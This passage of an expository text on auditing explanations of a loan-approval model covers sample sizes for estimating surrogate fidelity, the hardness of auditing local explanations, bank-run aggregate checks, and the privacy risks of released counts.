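A fairly small number of real applications can establish what unlimited synthetic ones can't. Suppose the auditor obtains *n* independent real inputs from P and finds that the surrogate agrees with the model on a share F̂ of them. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent values is likely to be from its expected value, gives

Pr(|F̂ − F| ≥ *t*) ≤ 2 exp(−2*nt*²)

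where F is the true fidelity on P. To be within 5 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, set *t* = 0.05 and require the right-hand side to be at most 0.05:

2 exp(−0.005*n*) ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln(40)/0.005 ≈ 737.8

So 738 real inputs are enough for a margin of 5 points. A margin of 10 points needs only 185, and a margin of 1 point needs 18,445. These numbers don't depend on how many features the data has, how complicated the model is or how many customers the bank has.

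The auditor doesn't need to know whether these applicants repaid their loans, because the audit compares the surrogate's predictions with the model's. A company that has lost its training data could therefore use new applications as soon as they arrive. The result would apply to current applicants, who may differ from those in the lost records.

A smaller sample can expose a large failure. A sample of 20 real clients has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points, but it would almost certainly have been enough to show that the credit-card tree's 82.7 percent fidelity on artificial clients did not hold for real ones.

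The calculation assumes that the auditor chose the surrogate before seeing the test cases. If the auditor tries 100 surrogates on the same cases and picks the best, one of them may score well by luck. Dividing the 5 percent chance of error among all 100 raises the required number of test cases from 738 to 1,659. If the auditor keeps adjusting a tree until it matches the test cases, a high score means very little, because a deep enough tree could match all of them and still be wrong about other applicants.

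The cases also have to be independent and representative. Applications from 738 people who complained to a regulator would show only how well the surrogate describes the model's treatment of people who complain, and applications from a single branch would be similarly limited to that branch.

### Rules that cover few people

An auditor can learn little from an overall fidelity figure about a rule that applies to 1 percent of applicants. A sample of 738 would include about seven of them. Even if the rule matched the model's prediction for all seven, it could still disagree with the model for up to about 35 percent of the applicants it covers, at the same level of confidence. To estimate the rule's fidelity within 5 points, the auditor needs 738 applicants covered by the rule, which means sampling about 73,800 at random.

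Someone with access to the records can avoid this by selecting applicants separately for each rule. The auditor can then calculate overall fidelity by multiplying each rule's fidelity by the share of applicants it covers and adding the results. If the rules overlap, the auditor must count each applicant only under the rule that determines the surrogate's prediction.

Local explanations take this problem to an extreme, because each one may apply to very few people. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study an auditor who sees a random sample of real cases, with the model's prediction and an explanation for each, but can't choose new inputs. Each explanation consists of a region *R*ₓ around a case *x* and a simple classifier *g*ₓ that is supposed to match the model there. The error of one explanation is

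L(*x*) = Pr(*g*ₓ(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*′) | *x*′ in *R*ₓ)

for a real case *x*′. The auditor wants to estimate the share of explanations whose error exceeds a chosen threshold.

To test an explanation, the auditor needs other real cases in the region the explanation covers. If each region contains one in 10,000 applicants and the auditor has 5,000 others to compare, about 61 percent of the explanations will have nobody to test them on. Combining weak evidence from many regions doesn't always help. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct models for which a few cases in each region provide no information about whether the explanations are accurate.

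They prove that the number of cases needed can grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the smallest share of real cases in any region. With too few cases, any auditing method gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time for some combination of model and explanations. They also describe a method that works with enough cases. It sets aside part of the sample and uses the rest to test the explanations for that part.

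The regions can be extremely small. In one of their examples, the data lies on three concentric spheres in *d* dimensions, and the model assigns one class to the middle sphere and the other class to the inner and outer ones. For any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation is either wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in its region or applies to at most 3¹⁻ᵈ of all cases. The credit-card data has 23 features, and in 23 dimensions that limit is about one case in 31 billion.

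Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg designed this data to be difficult, so the figure doesn't carry over to loan applications. They think Anchor can produce auditable explanations for tables with few features, because it looks for rules that cover many cases. Their results also don't apply to Shapley values, which have no clear region. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026), which studies how to learn the average label around each point, supports their negative result. Its own results apply directly to explanations like Anchor's, which predict a single class throughout a region, and imply that auditing very small regions requires very large samples.

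Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that customers who pool their decisions and explanations can never guarantee that the explanations are accurate. They suggest an independent auditor with more access, perhaps to the model's parameters or training data. Querying the model would solve part of the problem, because the auditor could test as many invented cases as needed in the region each explanation covers. However, an explanation's error depends on which real cases occur in that region, so the auditor would still need either the distribution of real cases or a proof that covers the whole region.

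### Letting the data holder run the check

If the bank is willing to cooperate, it can do the comparison without giving the auditor any records. The auditor sends the surrogate to the bank, which runs it and the model on every real application. For each rule, the bank returns the number of applicants covered and the number for whom the rule gives the model's prediction. Suppose it returns these totals for an invented surrogate with three rules that do not overlap:

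| Rule | Applicants covered | Model agrees | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 7,840 | 98% |
| B | 1,900 | 1,805 | 95% |
| C | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,685 | 96.9% |

Rule C is wrong more often than it is right, even though the overall figure looks excellent. The bank has used all its records, so these figures describe those applicants without sampling error. The column of applicants covered would be useful even by itself. In the credit-card study, it would have shown that almost all the real clients reached the same leaf of the tree.

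The auditor has to trust the bank to use the right records and the model it actually runs, and the bank may have reason to make the explanations look harmless. The auditor can submit some queries to check that they and the bank are using the same model, but can't confirm the totals without the records. An independent examiner who visits the bank could run the comparison instead.

Totals can also reveal private information. Suppose someone knows that the bank has only one customer over 90 in a certain village. If a rule for customers over 90 in that village with at least two late payments covers one person, the count reveals that this customer has paid late at least twice. Refusing to release counts below ten would prevent this, but larger counts can reveal the same thing when combined. Suppose one rule covers everyone in the village with at least two late payments, and another covers the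 same people except those over 90. If the counts are 400 and 399, the customer over 90 must have at least two late payments.

Vidal and Ferry include predictions and explanations among the released materials that can create privacy risks. One protection they list is differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to limit what a result can reveal about any one person. The bank would also have to limit the number of requests, since someone could remove the noise by averaging many answers to the same question.

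Noise hardly affects the overall result but can make the count useless for a rule that covers few applicants. If the noise in the number of agreements has a standard deviation of 3, it changes the fidelity for 30,000 applicants by about 0.01 percentage points and the fidelity for a group of 10 by about 30 points. The bank could combine small rules before counting, but that might hide a rule that is usually wrong. An examiner who can see the exact counts inside the bank could check each small rule and report only which ones are unreliable, although that would still reveal a little about the people those rules cover.
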